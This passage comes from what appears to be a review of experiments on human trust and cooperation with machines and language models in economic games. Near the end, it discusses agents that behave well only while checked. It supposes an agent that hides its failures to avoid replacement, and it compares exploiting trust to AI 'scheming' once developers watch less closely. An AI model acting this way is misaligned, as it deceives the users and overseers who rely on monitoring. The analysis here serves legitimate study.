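Most participants stated two choices, one in case the other person decided and one in case ChatGPT did. They trusted the person 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62% of the time (*d* ≈ 0.26). They were also less cooperative in the other games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, when ChatGPT decided. Nearly half had used ChatGPT before, but experience with it did not significantly reduce the effect.

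The drop disappeared in a version where the trustee could secretly hand the decision to ChatGPT, so trustors could not tell who was deciding. Participants trusted about as often as they did when they knew the trustee was human, even though they expected others to delegate often. If they had averaged their reactions to a person and to ChatGPT, only about 68% of them would have trusted. Perhaps refusing feels rude whenever the trustee might be a person, or perhaps people don't think about the program unless an experimenter asks them to.

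Two features of the setup may explain why people trusted less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding. ChatGPT was acting for a person who received whatever it kept, so trustors still had someone to resent if they lost. But that person was no longer making the choice, so trustors could refuse without offending her by implying that she was dishonest. Dunning's coin-flip experiment had the same structure, and people trusted less there too.

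A trustor may also resent a partner who leaves the decision to a program. Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, found that people will go to some cost to destroy the earnings of others who used a language model for a task, and that they punish heavier use more. Dvorak and colleagues' experiment gives a way to check this explanation, because in some versions the trustee chose to delegate and in others a random draw put ChatGPT in charge. They combined the decisions in all five games into one index, in which higher scores meant choices that led to better payoffs:

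| How ChatGPT came to decide | Score towards a person | Score towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | .69 | .65 |
| The other player delegated | .71 | .63 |

The gap was twice as large when the other player had delegated, partly because people treated players slightly better if they had kept the decision for themselves. A gap remained even when nobody had chosen to delegate, so resentment of that choice cannot be the whole explanation.

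The simplest possibility is that people expected ChatGPT to repay less. They rated it slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). They were right about the trust game, where ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little as a trustee. Participants received no feedback during the experiment, so they must have been guessing. Still, under any account of trust, including Coleman's, a trustor who thinks a partner is less likely to repay should trust it less.

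Having a person keep the machine's earnings does not seem to lower trust by itself. Schniter's trustors sent $6.18 when another participant kept the robot's earnings and $6.11 when nobody did. The main difference between the two experiments is that Schniter's trustors knew the robot repaid as people do, while Dvorak's had to guess what a language model would do. But a drop as large as Dvorak's would have been about 90 cents in Schniter's game, which is close to the smallest drop an experiment this small could rule out.

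### Twenty rounds with the same partner

All the experiments described so far were single encounters. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) had 148 participants play 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some labelled as human and some as AI. A program controlled all six and repaid 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, but participants did not know these rates.

Participants invested equally often in both kinds of trustee at first, then came to invest more often in the AI. The difference arose after losses, when participants were less likely to stop investing if the trustee was an AI. Successful rounds had the same effect with both kinds of trustee. Investment in human trustees fell faster the less often they repaid, but the repayment rate did not significantly affect how investment in AI trustees changed over time.

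Tan and colleagues described this with a model from reinforcement learning, in which people update the value of a choice after each result. Let *V* be the value a participant attaches to investing, and let *r* be 1 if the trustee repays and 0 if it does not. After each round:

- new *V* = *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

The learning rate *a* determines how much each result changes *V*. Suppose *V* starts at .50 and the trustee fails to repay twice. With a learning rate of .40, *V* falls to .30 and then .18. With a rate of .20, it falls only to .40 and then .32. These rates are invented for illustration. Tan and colleagues found that participants learned more slowly from an AI's failures to repay than from a person's, but equally fast from repayments. Participants' choices also followed *V* less closely with an AI, which would keep some of them investing in a poor partner.

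The results fit betrayal aversion, since a person's failure to repay may hurt more than a program's and so leave a stronger impression. But a participant may also stop investing in a person to punish him, hoping he will behave better next time. This can work on a person, as in Kreps's repeated game, but not on a program that repays at random. Participants who believed the human trustees were real therefore had a reason to react more strongly to them, whether or not they felt betrayed.

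Greater patience with the AI may not be an advantage. Two trustees who repay 25% of the time are equally good bets whatever their labels, so participants were either too patient with the AI or too quick to give up on people. In *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* (2025), people played a 50-round trust game with partners described as human or AI, and they did adjust their investments to their experience with a partner.

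Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, also found that people were more patient with a machine. Each participant had $50 and could lend up to $13 a round to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, that collected boxes in a virtual maze. In the third and fourth of five rounds, the partner let the participant down by playing badly, by collecting boxes that only the partner could profit from, or by returning less than promised. All three kinds of failure led to the same repayment and had the same effect on lending. People lent less and less to both partners, but after the first failure they lent more to the robot than to the person.

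This is weak evidence. Only 44 people took part, and the robot sat near the participant, moving and talking, while the human partner was in another room. Alarcon and colleagues add that participants may have wondered why a robot would keep money at all.

### Making the machine more like a person

If people respond to a partner's humanity, they should risk a different amount on a more humanlike machine. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each participant chatted with a language model for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response times, wrote informally and asked friendly questions. The least humanlike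 version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

Participants then played a single trust game with the chatbot. They could send it any part of 100 points, which were worth real money, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent. Participants learned that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, but not how it would decide.

The humanlike design led participants to rate the chatbot as more humanlike, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and to send it more messages (*d* = 0.25). But they risked the same amount on it (*d* = 0.002), and the experiment was large enough to rule out even a small effect of 0.2 in either direction. The design's effects may differ between countries. Brazilians said they trusted the humanlike chatbot more, while Japanese participants said they trusted one of the humanlike versions less. These results are tentative because each version had only about 100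 participants per country.

Participants considered the humanlike chatbot no more competent or intelligent than the plain one, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think is why stakes did not change. Their explanation fits the view that trustors care mainly about how likely they are to be repaid. However, everyone knew the partner was a language model. A friendly name may make a program seem more humanlike without making anyone believe it can feel insulted or betray them. The experiment also had no human trustee, so it does not show whether people would have risked more on a person.

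### What people say and what they stake

Most research on attitudes to AI covers a much wider range of decisions than trust games. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). So a person might prefer a program to estimate a journey time but want a human doctor to consider her particular case.

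It is hard to say which group a trust game belongs to, because returning $20 takes no special skill and an anonymous trustor has no personal circumstances to consider. The preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did, which is the result most relevant to trust games. Someone may praise an AI on a questionnaire and still be reluctant to depend on it.

In Alarcon and colleagues' experiment, participants who had been let down lent more to the robot than to the person, but they did not rate the robot as significantly more able, benevolent or honest. A questionnaire alone would have missed the difference. This could happen if, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser argued, people dislike being let down by a person for reasons unrelated to how trustworthy they think that person is. In Dvorak's experiment, by contrast, both the ratings and the choices showed that people trusted ChatGPT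 less.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results form a pattern if we compare how well each machine repaid:

| Experiment | The machine's repayments | Stakes on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Schniter and colleagues | Copied from people | Equal |
| Delle Foglie and colleagues | Matched to people's | Higher |
| Tan and colleagues | Same rates as the human partners | Equal at first, then higher |
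| Alarcon and colleagues | Same script as the human partner | Equal at first, then higher |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Lower than people's | Lower |

People risked less on the machine than on a person only in the experiment that did not match the machine's repayments to a person's. A meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, supports this reading. It combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a person or an artificial agent that performed equally well. It found no significant difference in trusting behaviour, and strong statistical evidence that there was none on average. The evidence on what people said about their trust was less clear.

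Zhou and colleagues also found that people behaved less generously towards agents, for instance giving them less in dictator games. Kovacs and colleagues found that generosity was the best predictor of how much people send in a trust game. If people are less generous to machines but risk as much on them, something else is probably increasing the amount they send. Less fear of betrayal is an obvious candidate, but this is a conjecture because the two findings come from different studies.

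Schniter's robot gained nothing by keeping money, so in Abbass's terms its trustors were gambling on reliability instead of playing a trust game. But its repayments matched those of people who had been tempted to keep the money, so trusting it was exactly as risky as trusting them. Trustors who cared about their chances of being repaid had no reason to treat it differently. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues supplied a temptation more directly by telling participants that an AI wanted points, but this works only if participants believe it.

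How the researchers asked for decisions may matter too. Dvorak's participants considered a person and ChatGPT side by side, while Schniter's trustors met only one kind of partner. A side-by-side comparison draws attention to the difference. Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger in studies where each participant saw only one option.

### An experiment that could settle the question

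A better test would vary who decides while keeping everything else the same. Each trustor would have one of three trustees: a person, a program that copies people's past decisions, or a language model. The experimenters would record the language model's decisions in advance and select a set in which it repaid as often as people do. A human trustee would keep whatever they didn't repay. If the trustee was a program or language model, another participant would receive that money, as in Schniter's third version. The experimenters would tell half of the trustors the repayment rate.

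The competing explanations then make different predictions about stakes on the two machines compared with the person:

| If trustors mainly | When they know the odds | When they don't know the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Fear betrayal | Higher on both machines | Higher on both machines |
| Feel that refusing a person is rude | About equal | Lower on both machines |
| Expect language models to repay less | Equal | Lower on the language model only |

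Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability would take nearly 400 trustors in each of the six groups, about five times as many as in each of Schniter's groups. The experimenters should also ask trustors who don't know the odds to estimate them, and pay a small amount for accuracy. If only the trustors who expected the language model to repay less often than a person staked less on it, they would be treating it as a worse bet. If even those who expected it to repay as often as a person staked less on it, the expected odds could not explain the difference.

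## Do people return a machine's cooperation?

Suppose a program is the trustor in the two-option trust game and has sent a student its $10. She must decide whether to repay it. She does not have to predict what the program will do, because it has already moved. Her choice depends on whether she cares about its loss and whether she feels obliged to repay a machine. So people who risk as much on a machine as on a person may still be less likely to repay a machine.

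People tend to cooperate less when they know that their partner is a machine, a drop that researchers call the machine penalty. They may defect out of distrust, because they expect the machine to defect, or they may expect it to cooperate and want to exploit it. Trustees' choices help to separate these two motives, since a trustee who keeps the money cannot be protecting herself.

### Exploitation without guilt

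*The art of compensation*, a study of mixed teams of people and programs, cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people became more selfish when some of the other players were artificial. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Deroy and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to test whether distrust was the reason. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as people, but they cooperated less with the AI and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

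Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, later repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier study. In the trust game, each player got 30 points if the trustor declined to trust the trustee, and 70 if the trustee honoured her trust. Betrayal gave the trustee 100 and the trustor nothing. Everyone played once, without talking, and the AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

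| Share who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustors | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trustees | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma players | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American trustors trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person, but American trustees honoured the AI's trust less than half as often as a person's. If a trustee counts each of the trustor's points as worth *w* of her own, honouring trust is worth 70 + 70*w* to her and betraying it is worth 100, so she honours it if *w* is above 3/7, or about .43. Three quarters of American trustees acted as if a person's points were worth at least that much to them, but only a third did so for an AI's points.

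Participants also rated their guilt from 0 to 6 after the game. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, the average was 0.7 in the United States and 2.5 in Japan. Karpus and colleagues had predicted that Japanese participants would exploit the AI too, though perhaps less. Japanese trustees honoured the AI's trust somewhat less often than a person's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference, though the gap was significantly smaller than in the United States.

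It is hard to say which difference between the countries matters. More people in Japan than in the United States believe that robots can feel emotions, which would fit the guilt ratings. However, a survey of 50 studies found that people in Japan see robots less positively than people in several Western countries do.

A trustee may also feel little guilt because she thinks nobody loses anything. The introduction to the AI in this experiment mentioned the points it could earn, but not anyone who would receive them. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* examined the instructions in 160 studies and found only two that paid a machine's earnings to the person who had programmed it. Another seven paid them to someone who had no part in the task, and in 14 the instructions said the machine itself earned the money. In the paper's own experiment, with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated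 more when a person received the machine's earnings. Some of what looks like exploitation therefore probably comes from a reasonable belief that a program has no use for money.

Another possible reason is that people think less about a machine's point of view. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes a brain-imaging study of rock-paper-scissors. A region linked to working out other people's intentions was active when participants played a person, but not when they played a program that followed a known rule.

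### Playing the same machine again

An American trustee who kept the AI's points had no further dealings with it. In a repeated game, a player who exploits a partner can lose that partner's future cooperation, so the machine penalty might shrink.

In 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot, and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. According to Yasseri and colleagues, bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. What participants were told therefore affected their cooperation, even though they could see how their partner played.

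*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared single and repeated games in a Spanish laboratory experiment. The artificial agent played on behalf of a person. In single games, students cooperated with it as often as with people. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated with it less than with people and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

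If a longer relationship protected machines, we would expect the opposite result. As in the two-round trust game, a selfish player's only reason to cooperate early would be to earn cooperation later. Perhaps the students thought that a program would keep cooperating whatever they did. The result also shows that having a person behind the machine does not always prevent exploitation.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, tested the effect of the label alone. Thirty people played 50 silent rounds with each of three partners, described to them as a person, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were the same language model, GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed person and in about 48% with either supposed machine. This gap is small, and its size is uncertain with only thirty participants. It was about the same whether participants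 thought they were playing with a rule-based program or a language model.

### One conversation is enough

The partners in these repeated games could communicate only through their moves. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) gave an algorithm a set of ready-made messages to send. The messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation with people, to about the level that pairs of people reached.

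Language models can hold a conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in British laboratories play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Most played with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and knew that their partner was an AI. One group could not talk to it, another chatted with it once before each game, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another participant.

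Each person played seven games, with a new human partner or a reset AI each time. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. A player got 37 points for defecting alone, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. By the condition for repeated games given earlier, cooperation can last if the continuation probability is at least:

- (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 7/20 = .35

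The game's .80 chance of another round was well above this threshold. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns an average of 30/0.2 = 150 points, while defecting throughout earns 37 + 0.8 × 17/0.2 = 105.

Cooperation is still a bet on the partner. If the partner always defects, a player who cooperates until betrayed gets 0 + 68 = 68, and one who defects from the start gets 85. Let *p* be the chance that the partner cooperates until betrayed, with constant defection as the only alternative:

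- Starting cooperatively is worth 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*)
- Defecting throughout is worth 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*)
- The two are equal when 45*p* = 17(1 − *p*), so *p* is about .27

Even a selfish player should therefore cooperate unless she is quite pessimistic about her partner. She had little reason to be pessimistic about GPT-5.2, which opened almost every game by cooperating.

| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
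|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

One chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. People who could chat cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a person. Their cooperation rate was about eight points higher with the AI, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance and fell to three points in the last three games.

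Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the participant was almost always the first to defect. This apparent exploitation left participants worse off because GPT-5.2 nearly always retaliated, often until the game ended. A participant who kept defecting could expect about 105 points instead of a possible 150. The chat may have worked mainly by showing people that the AI would cooperate if they did and retaliate if they didn't. If so, they cooperated partly out of self-interest, and their cooperation does not show that they felt they owed the machine anything.

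The comparison has some weaknesses. The groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, and the other two groups played in Birmingham. Before each round, participants had two minutes to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds to chat with a person, because the AI took time to respond. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect the change of location to matter, since both laboratories recruit similar students. Location probably does not explain a gap of 35 points, but it could more easily explain a gap of eight.

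### Reciprocity or unconditional cooperation?

Anwar and Georgalos then estimated which rules people were following. A player who uses tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. One who uses grim trigger never cooperates again after a betrayal, like the trustor in Kreps's repeated game. The table shows the estimated share of participants using each of four rules, with two rarer ones left out:

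| Rule | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |

When people could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common rule with a person and unconditional cooperation the most common with the AI. This suggests that people watched a human partner for signs of betrayal and gave the AI more leeway, but there was little evidence to tell the two rules apart. They lead to the same choices until the partner defects, and only 16% of rounds with the AI and frequent chat came after any defection. The drop in tit-for-tat with the AI is statistically clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation could be due to chance. The pattern also depends on chatting every round, since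 grim trigger was the most common rule after a single chat.

The paper also concludes that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. However, these figures combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2. When the two chatted before every round, people wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 messages that contained a threat, so the finding about empty threats must mostly describe the AI. People's cooperation rate of 85% is better evidence that they kept their agreements.

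### When talk fails

An agreement with a machine does not always hold. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had people play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each time. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and participants knew whether their partner was a person or a machine. Each language-model agent was cooperative, selfish or fair. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, selfish agents tried to maximise their own payoff, and fair agents balanced their own interest with the common interest, slightly favouring their own.

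All three kinds of agent often reached agreements to cooperate, but only the fair agents received as much cooperation as human partners did. Participants cooperated substantially less with the cooperative agents than with a person (*d* = −0.52), even though these agents always kept their word. The machine penalty can therefore persist when people talk to a reliable machine.

Wang's result probably differs from Anwar and Georgalos's because GPT-5.2 could retaliate in later rounds, whereas Wang's participants moved on to another partner and so lost nothing by exploiting a machine that had promised to cooperate.

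It is less clear why people treated the fair agents better, since they could have exploited those without penalty too. Wang and colleagues found that participants cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. But the three kinds of agent also wrote different messages, so this doesn't show that a few broken promises make people more cooperative. A social norm is a more plausible explanation. Participants who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated, and these estimates best predicted their own cooperation. But they gave the estimates after playing, so some may have assumed that others had behaved as they had.

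### What others expect

People may repay a person partly because others would think badly of them if they didn't. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, ran five studies with 7,917 people to test whether this pressure protects machines too. A helper decides whether to share money with a beneficiary who has none. If the helper doesn't share, a punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the helper's. A trustor then sees what the helper or the punisher did and plays a trust game with that player.

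| | Beneficiary is a person | Beneficiary is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a refusal to share | 48% | 27% |
| Trust in helpers who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Trust in helpers who did not share | 14% | 27% |

Helpers who refused to share with a bot were less likely to be punished than those who refused to share with a person, and trustors forgave them more readily. Punishers also had less reason to act, because punishing a refusal to share raised trust in the punisher by 5 percentage points when the beneficiary was a bot, compared with 21 points when it was a person. In their own explanations, 47% of helpers mentioned moral or other principles when the beneficiary was a person and 21% when it was a bot.

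Punishers fined bots that did not share with people about as often as they fined people who did not share with other people (42% and 48%). Participants apparently expected bots to share with people, but felt less need to share with bots.

Makovi and colleagues think that uncertainty about the norm explains part of the difference in how trustors treated people and bots. Trustors who believed that most people agreed with a norm rewarded helpers and punishers more for following it. Telling trustors how many people thought one should help reduced that difference under certain conditions.

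Rewards and punishments may also be needed. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which participants believed that all their partners were machines. Cooperation increased when players could punish one another, but the machine penalty disappeared only when they could also reward one another.

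### One machine among several people

Mutzner and colleagues grouped one bot with three people to play a public goods game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for more than two players. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token a player contributed returned only 1.5/4 = 0.375 of a token to her, so she always earned more by keeping it. But if everyone contributed everything, each player finished the round with 150 tokens.

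The researchers told some groups that the bot was a person and others that it was an AI. Across 236 participants, the average contribution differed by less than half a token between the two conditions, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five tokens. Under both labels, participants gave more when the rest of their group had given more in the previous round.

This is good evidence that one machine need not spoil cooperation in a group, but weak evidence about how people treat the machine itself. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had given. Whether the bot contributed everything or nothing made no significant difference. Participants could also exploit the bot only by giving less to two other people as well.

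### Repetition, talk and the type of machine

The experiments differ in three obvious ways that might explain their conflicting results:

| Experiment | Same partner again? | Talk? | Machine | Cooperation compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | No | No | Matched people's choices | Lower |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | No | No | Matched people's choices | No clear difference |
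| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, single games | No | No | Artificial agent | No clear difference |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, repeated games | Yes | No | Artificial agent | Lower |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | Language model | Slightly lower |
| Crandall and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Algorithm with ready-made messages | Similar |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Yes | Language model | At least as high |
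| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Language model | Similar for fair agents, otherwise lower |

Repetition alone does not explain the pattern, since Americans exploited the AI in single games, while the Spanish students did so only in repeated ones. The type of machine explains even less, since Crandall's algorithm with ready-made messages did well and Jiang's silent language model did not. People also responded similarly to Jiang's two machine labels.

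Talk is a better explanation. None of the experiments in which people could talk to the same machine over several rounds found a machine penalty. In a 2025 study cited by Anwar and Georgalos, talk also increased cooperation with language models in games played only once. But Wang's results show that talk does not always remove the penalty when a person can break an agreement and move on.

People probably return a machine's cooperation if they have agreed to cooperate and would lose something by defecting. This fits the calculated view of trust better than the view that people feel obliged to machines. An online experiment by Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) provides some support. People played indefinitely repeated games with learning algorithms, and the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit than when it imitated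 people. However, no experiment has varied both repetition and talk while comparing the same machine with a person.

### The missing silent pairs

Anwar and Georgalos nearly separated the effect of talk from that of the partner, but they had no group in which two people played in silence. We therefore can't tell whether their participants' 49% cooperation with the silent AI was low. If silent pairs of people had cooperated in 65% of rounds, for example, people would have cooperated 16 percentage points less with the silent AI, and talk would have removed that gap. There would have been no such gap to remove if silent pairs had cooperated in only 40% of rounds, because people would have favoured the AI even in silence.

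The nearest substitute is a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same payoffs and continuation probability, in which pairs of people who did not communicate cooperated only 26% of the time. But each player saw a signal of the other's move that was wrong one time in ten, and payoffs depended on that signal. This raises the break-even belief from about .27 to .40, so people should cooperate less whether their partner is a person or a machine.

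The missing group would need to play in the same laboratory as the others, with accurate signals. It would also help to pay the AI's earnings to another participant in half of the games. If people defected more against a silent AI than against a silent person only when nobody received the AI's earnings, they would be declining to give money to something that cannot use it. If they also did so when another participant received the earnings, they would be treating that person worse because a machine was playing for them.

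## Can incentives and reputation make an artificial agent trustworthy?

People seem to return a machine's cooperation mostly when they would lose something by defecting. A machine may likewise honour trust only if it would lose something by betraying it, but what a machine has to lose is less obvious. The selfish trustee in Kreps's repeated game returns $20 today because he wants another $20 tomorrow. A program has no use for the money, so something else must make its choices depend on future dealings, or make it honest even when there are none.

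### Substitutes for self-interest

The commercial interest of the business an agent works for may substitute for incentives of the agent's own. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, describe a sales assistant on a shop's website that can either recommend what suits the customer or push more expensive products and warranties. The assistant gains nothing either way, but the shop loses out if customers notice bad advice and go back to asking human staff. The shop therefore has a reason to make the assistant honest, at least about things customers can notice.

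But the shop may rent a language model that another company trains and regularly replaces. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports large changes between versions when 25 language models played 38 games. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with its later GPT-5 Nano. It rose from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. A good record under one version is weak evidence about the next, even if the assistant keeps its name. By Kreps's argument about firms, the shop still has a reason to test each new version, since its own name loses value if that version cheats customers.

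The threat of replacement deters an employee because he wants to keep his job, but it cannot deter a program whose choices take no account of being replaced. Replacement can still make honest agents more common through selection, if companies drop the agents that lose customers and keep the others. But companies can select only on conduct that somebody has observed. An agent that did take replacement into account might hide its failures instead of avoiding them.

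Training can make an agent cooperate even when it has nothing to gain at the time. Such an agent resembles the honest trustees whose presence allows reputation to sustain trust in a game with a known end. As with people, users have difficulty telling an honest agent from a dishonest one, because a dishonest agent can behave well while somebody is watching.

### Trust as checking less often

Han and colleagues built a mathematical model of this difficulty. Two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, the chance of another is 0.98, so a game lasts 50 rounds on average. A player can learn whether the partner cooperated only by checking, which takes 0.25 from the player's payoff. For the shop's customer, checking might mean spending half an hour comparing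 products elsewhere.

Each player follows one of five strategies:

- **Always cooperate**, without checking.
- **Always defect**, without checking.
- **Tit-for-tat**, which requires a check every round.
- **Trusting cooperation**, which starts as tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber his defections by three, the player cooperates every round and checks only one round in four. If she catches a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat for good.
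- **Exploiting trust**, which also starts as tit-for-tat, but switches to constant defection at the same threshold of three.

A hundred players use these strategies and sometimes copy one another. If player B earns *x* more per round than player A, then A adopts B's strategy with this probability:

- 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.1*x*))

When *x* is 1, this is only 52.5%, so chance matters a lot, but better strategies still tend to spread. Occasionally a player tries a new strategy at random. Han and colleagues measure a strategy's success by the share of time the whole population uses it. Players in the model don't have to look ahead, so it is a reasonable picture of programs that companies keep or drop according to results.

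Trusting cooperation was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat did equally well when checks were free, but it declined quickly as the cost rose. At high costs, constant defection was the most common strategy, although the population still cooperated more than it would have without the two trust-based strategies.

When relationships lasted 20 rounds on average, trusting cooperation did best at medium stakes. When Han and colleagues multiplied the game's payoffs by 1,000, exploiting trust became by far the most common strategy, because a single betrayal brought such a large gain. Longer relationships protected trusting players at higher stakes too. Trusting players did badly if they hardly ever checked on their partners. If checking also reduced their payoffs only slightly, the population cooperated less than it would have without them.

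The model puts trusting players at a disadvantage by assuming that exploiters know exactly when a partner stops checking every round. But it probably understates the risk they face from agents, because it places users and agents in one population with the same options and costs, whereas a real sales assistant may know far more about the customer than the customer knows about it.

### One check in five

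A worked example shows why these results occur. Suppose a customer deals with an agent for 50 rounds, with the payoffs above, and each check reduces her payoff by 0.25. She can check every round, or check the first three and then one round in five at random. The agent is either honest throughout or cheats from the fourth round on. For simplicity, she stops cooperating and checking once she catches it cheating.

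With an honest agent, checking every round reduces her payoff by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. Checking less reduces it by 3 × 0.25 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.1, which leaves her 9.4 better off.

With a cheat, a customer who checks every round is exploited once. One who checks a fifth of the time needs 1/0.2 = 5 rounds on average to catch it, and loses 1 in each. Her total results are:

| | Honest agent | Agent that cheats from round 4 |
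|---|---|---|
| **Checks every round** | 37.5 | 1.0 |
| **Checks one round in five after round 3** | 46.9 | −3.0 |

Checking less gains her 9.4 if the agent is honest and loses her 4 if it cheats. This is the better policy if the chance that the agent cheats is below 9.4 / 13.4, or about 70%. With only ten rounds, the limit falls to about 33%, because she has fewer rounds in which to save on checks. If the payoffs are a hundred times larger but a check still costs 0.25, the limit in the 50-round game is about 2%.

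If she checks one round in five, an agent that cheats from round 4 earns 2 a round for about five rounds, or 10 in all, while honesty would earn it 47 over the same period. That is enough to keep a selfish agent honest. If she checked only one round in fifty, cheating would earn it about 61, and a selfish agent would cheat. But checking deters only an agent whose choices depend on what it stands to earn.

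### Separating trust from cooperation

In most games, researchers see only whether people cooperate. A player who cooperates for 50 rounds but checks her partner in every one hardly seems to trust him. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, therefore treat trust as reduced monitoring, which researchers can measure without knowing what a player thinks. This definition applies equally to people and programs. It also gives one answer to the paradox of trust, because a player who checks less makes herself more vulnerable.

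They tested the same five strategies in two milder games as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so the only risk in cooperating is that the other won't. In a Snowdrift game, each player does best by defecting if the other cooperates, but by cooperating if the other defects.

Trusting cooperation was common in all three games, but it raised cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. In the Stag Hunt, it made little difference because players who always cooperated did well without checking on the other player. So trust can be common in a population without being the reason people cooperate.

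Perret and colleagues found that this result changes when players occasionally defect or cooperate by accident. Tit-for-tat answers an accidental defection with a deliberate one, so two such players can end up punishing each other for a single slip. A trusting player overlooks any slip in a round she doesn't check. With a moderate error rate, trust increased cooperation even in the Stag Hunt, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it helped most when players slipped 2% to 3% of the time. Checking one round in 25 instead of one in four increased cooperation in the milder games but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

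A reputation can replace some of this checking, but somebody has to check the reputation. Perret and colleagues point out that buyers already struggle to tell real reviews from fake ones, and language models make convincing fakes easy to produce. They also compare exploiting trust with "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training and pursues other goals once its developers watch it less closely. Their model doesn't allow lost trust to recover, so it cannot show whether an agent could benefit by repeatedly apologising and starting again.

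### What language models send and expect

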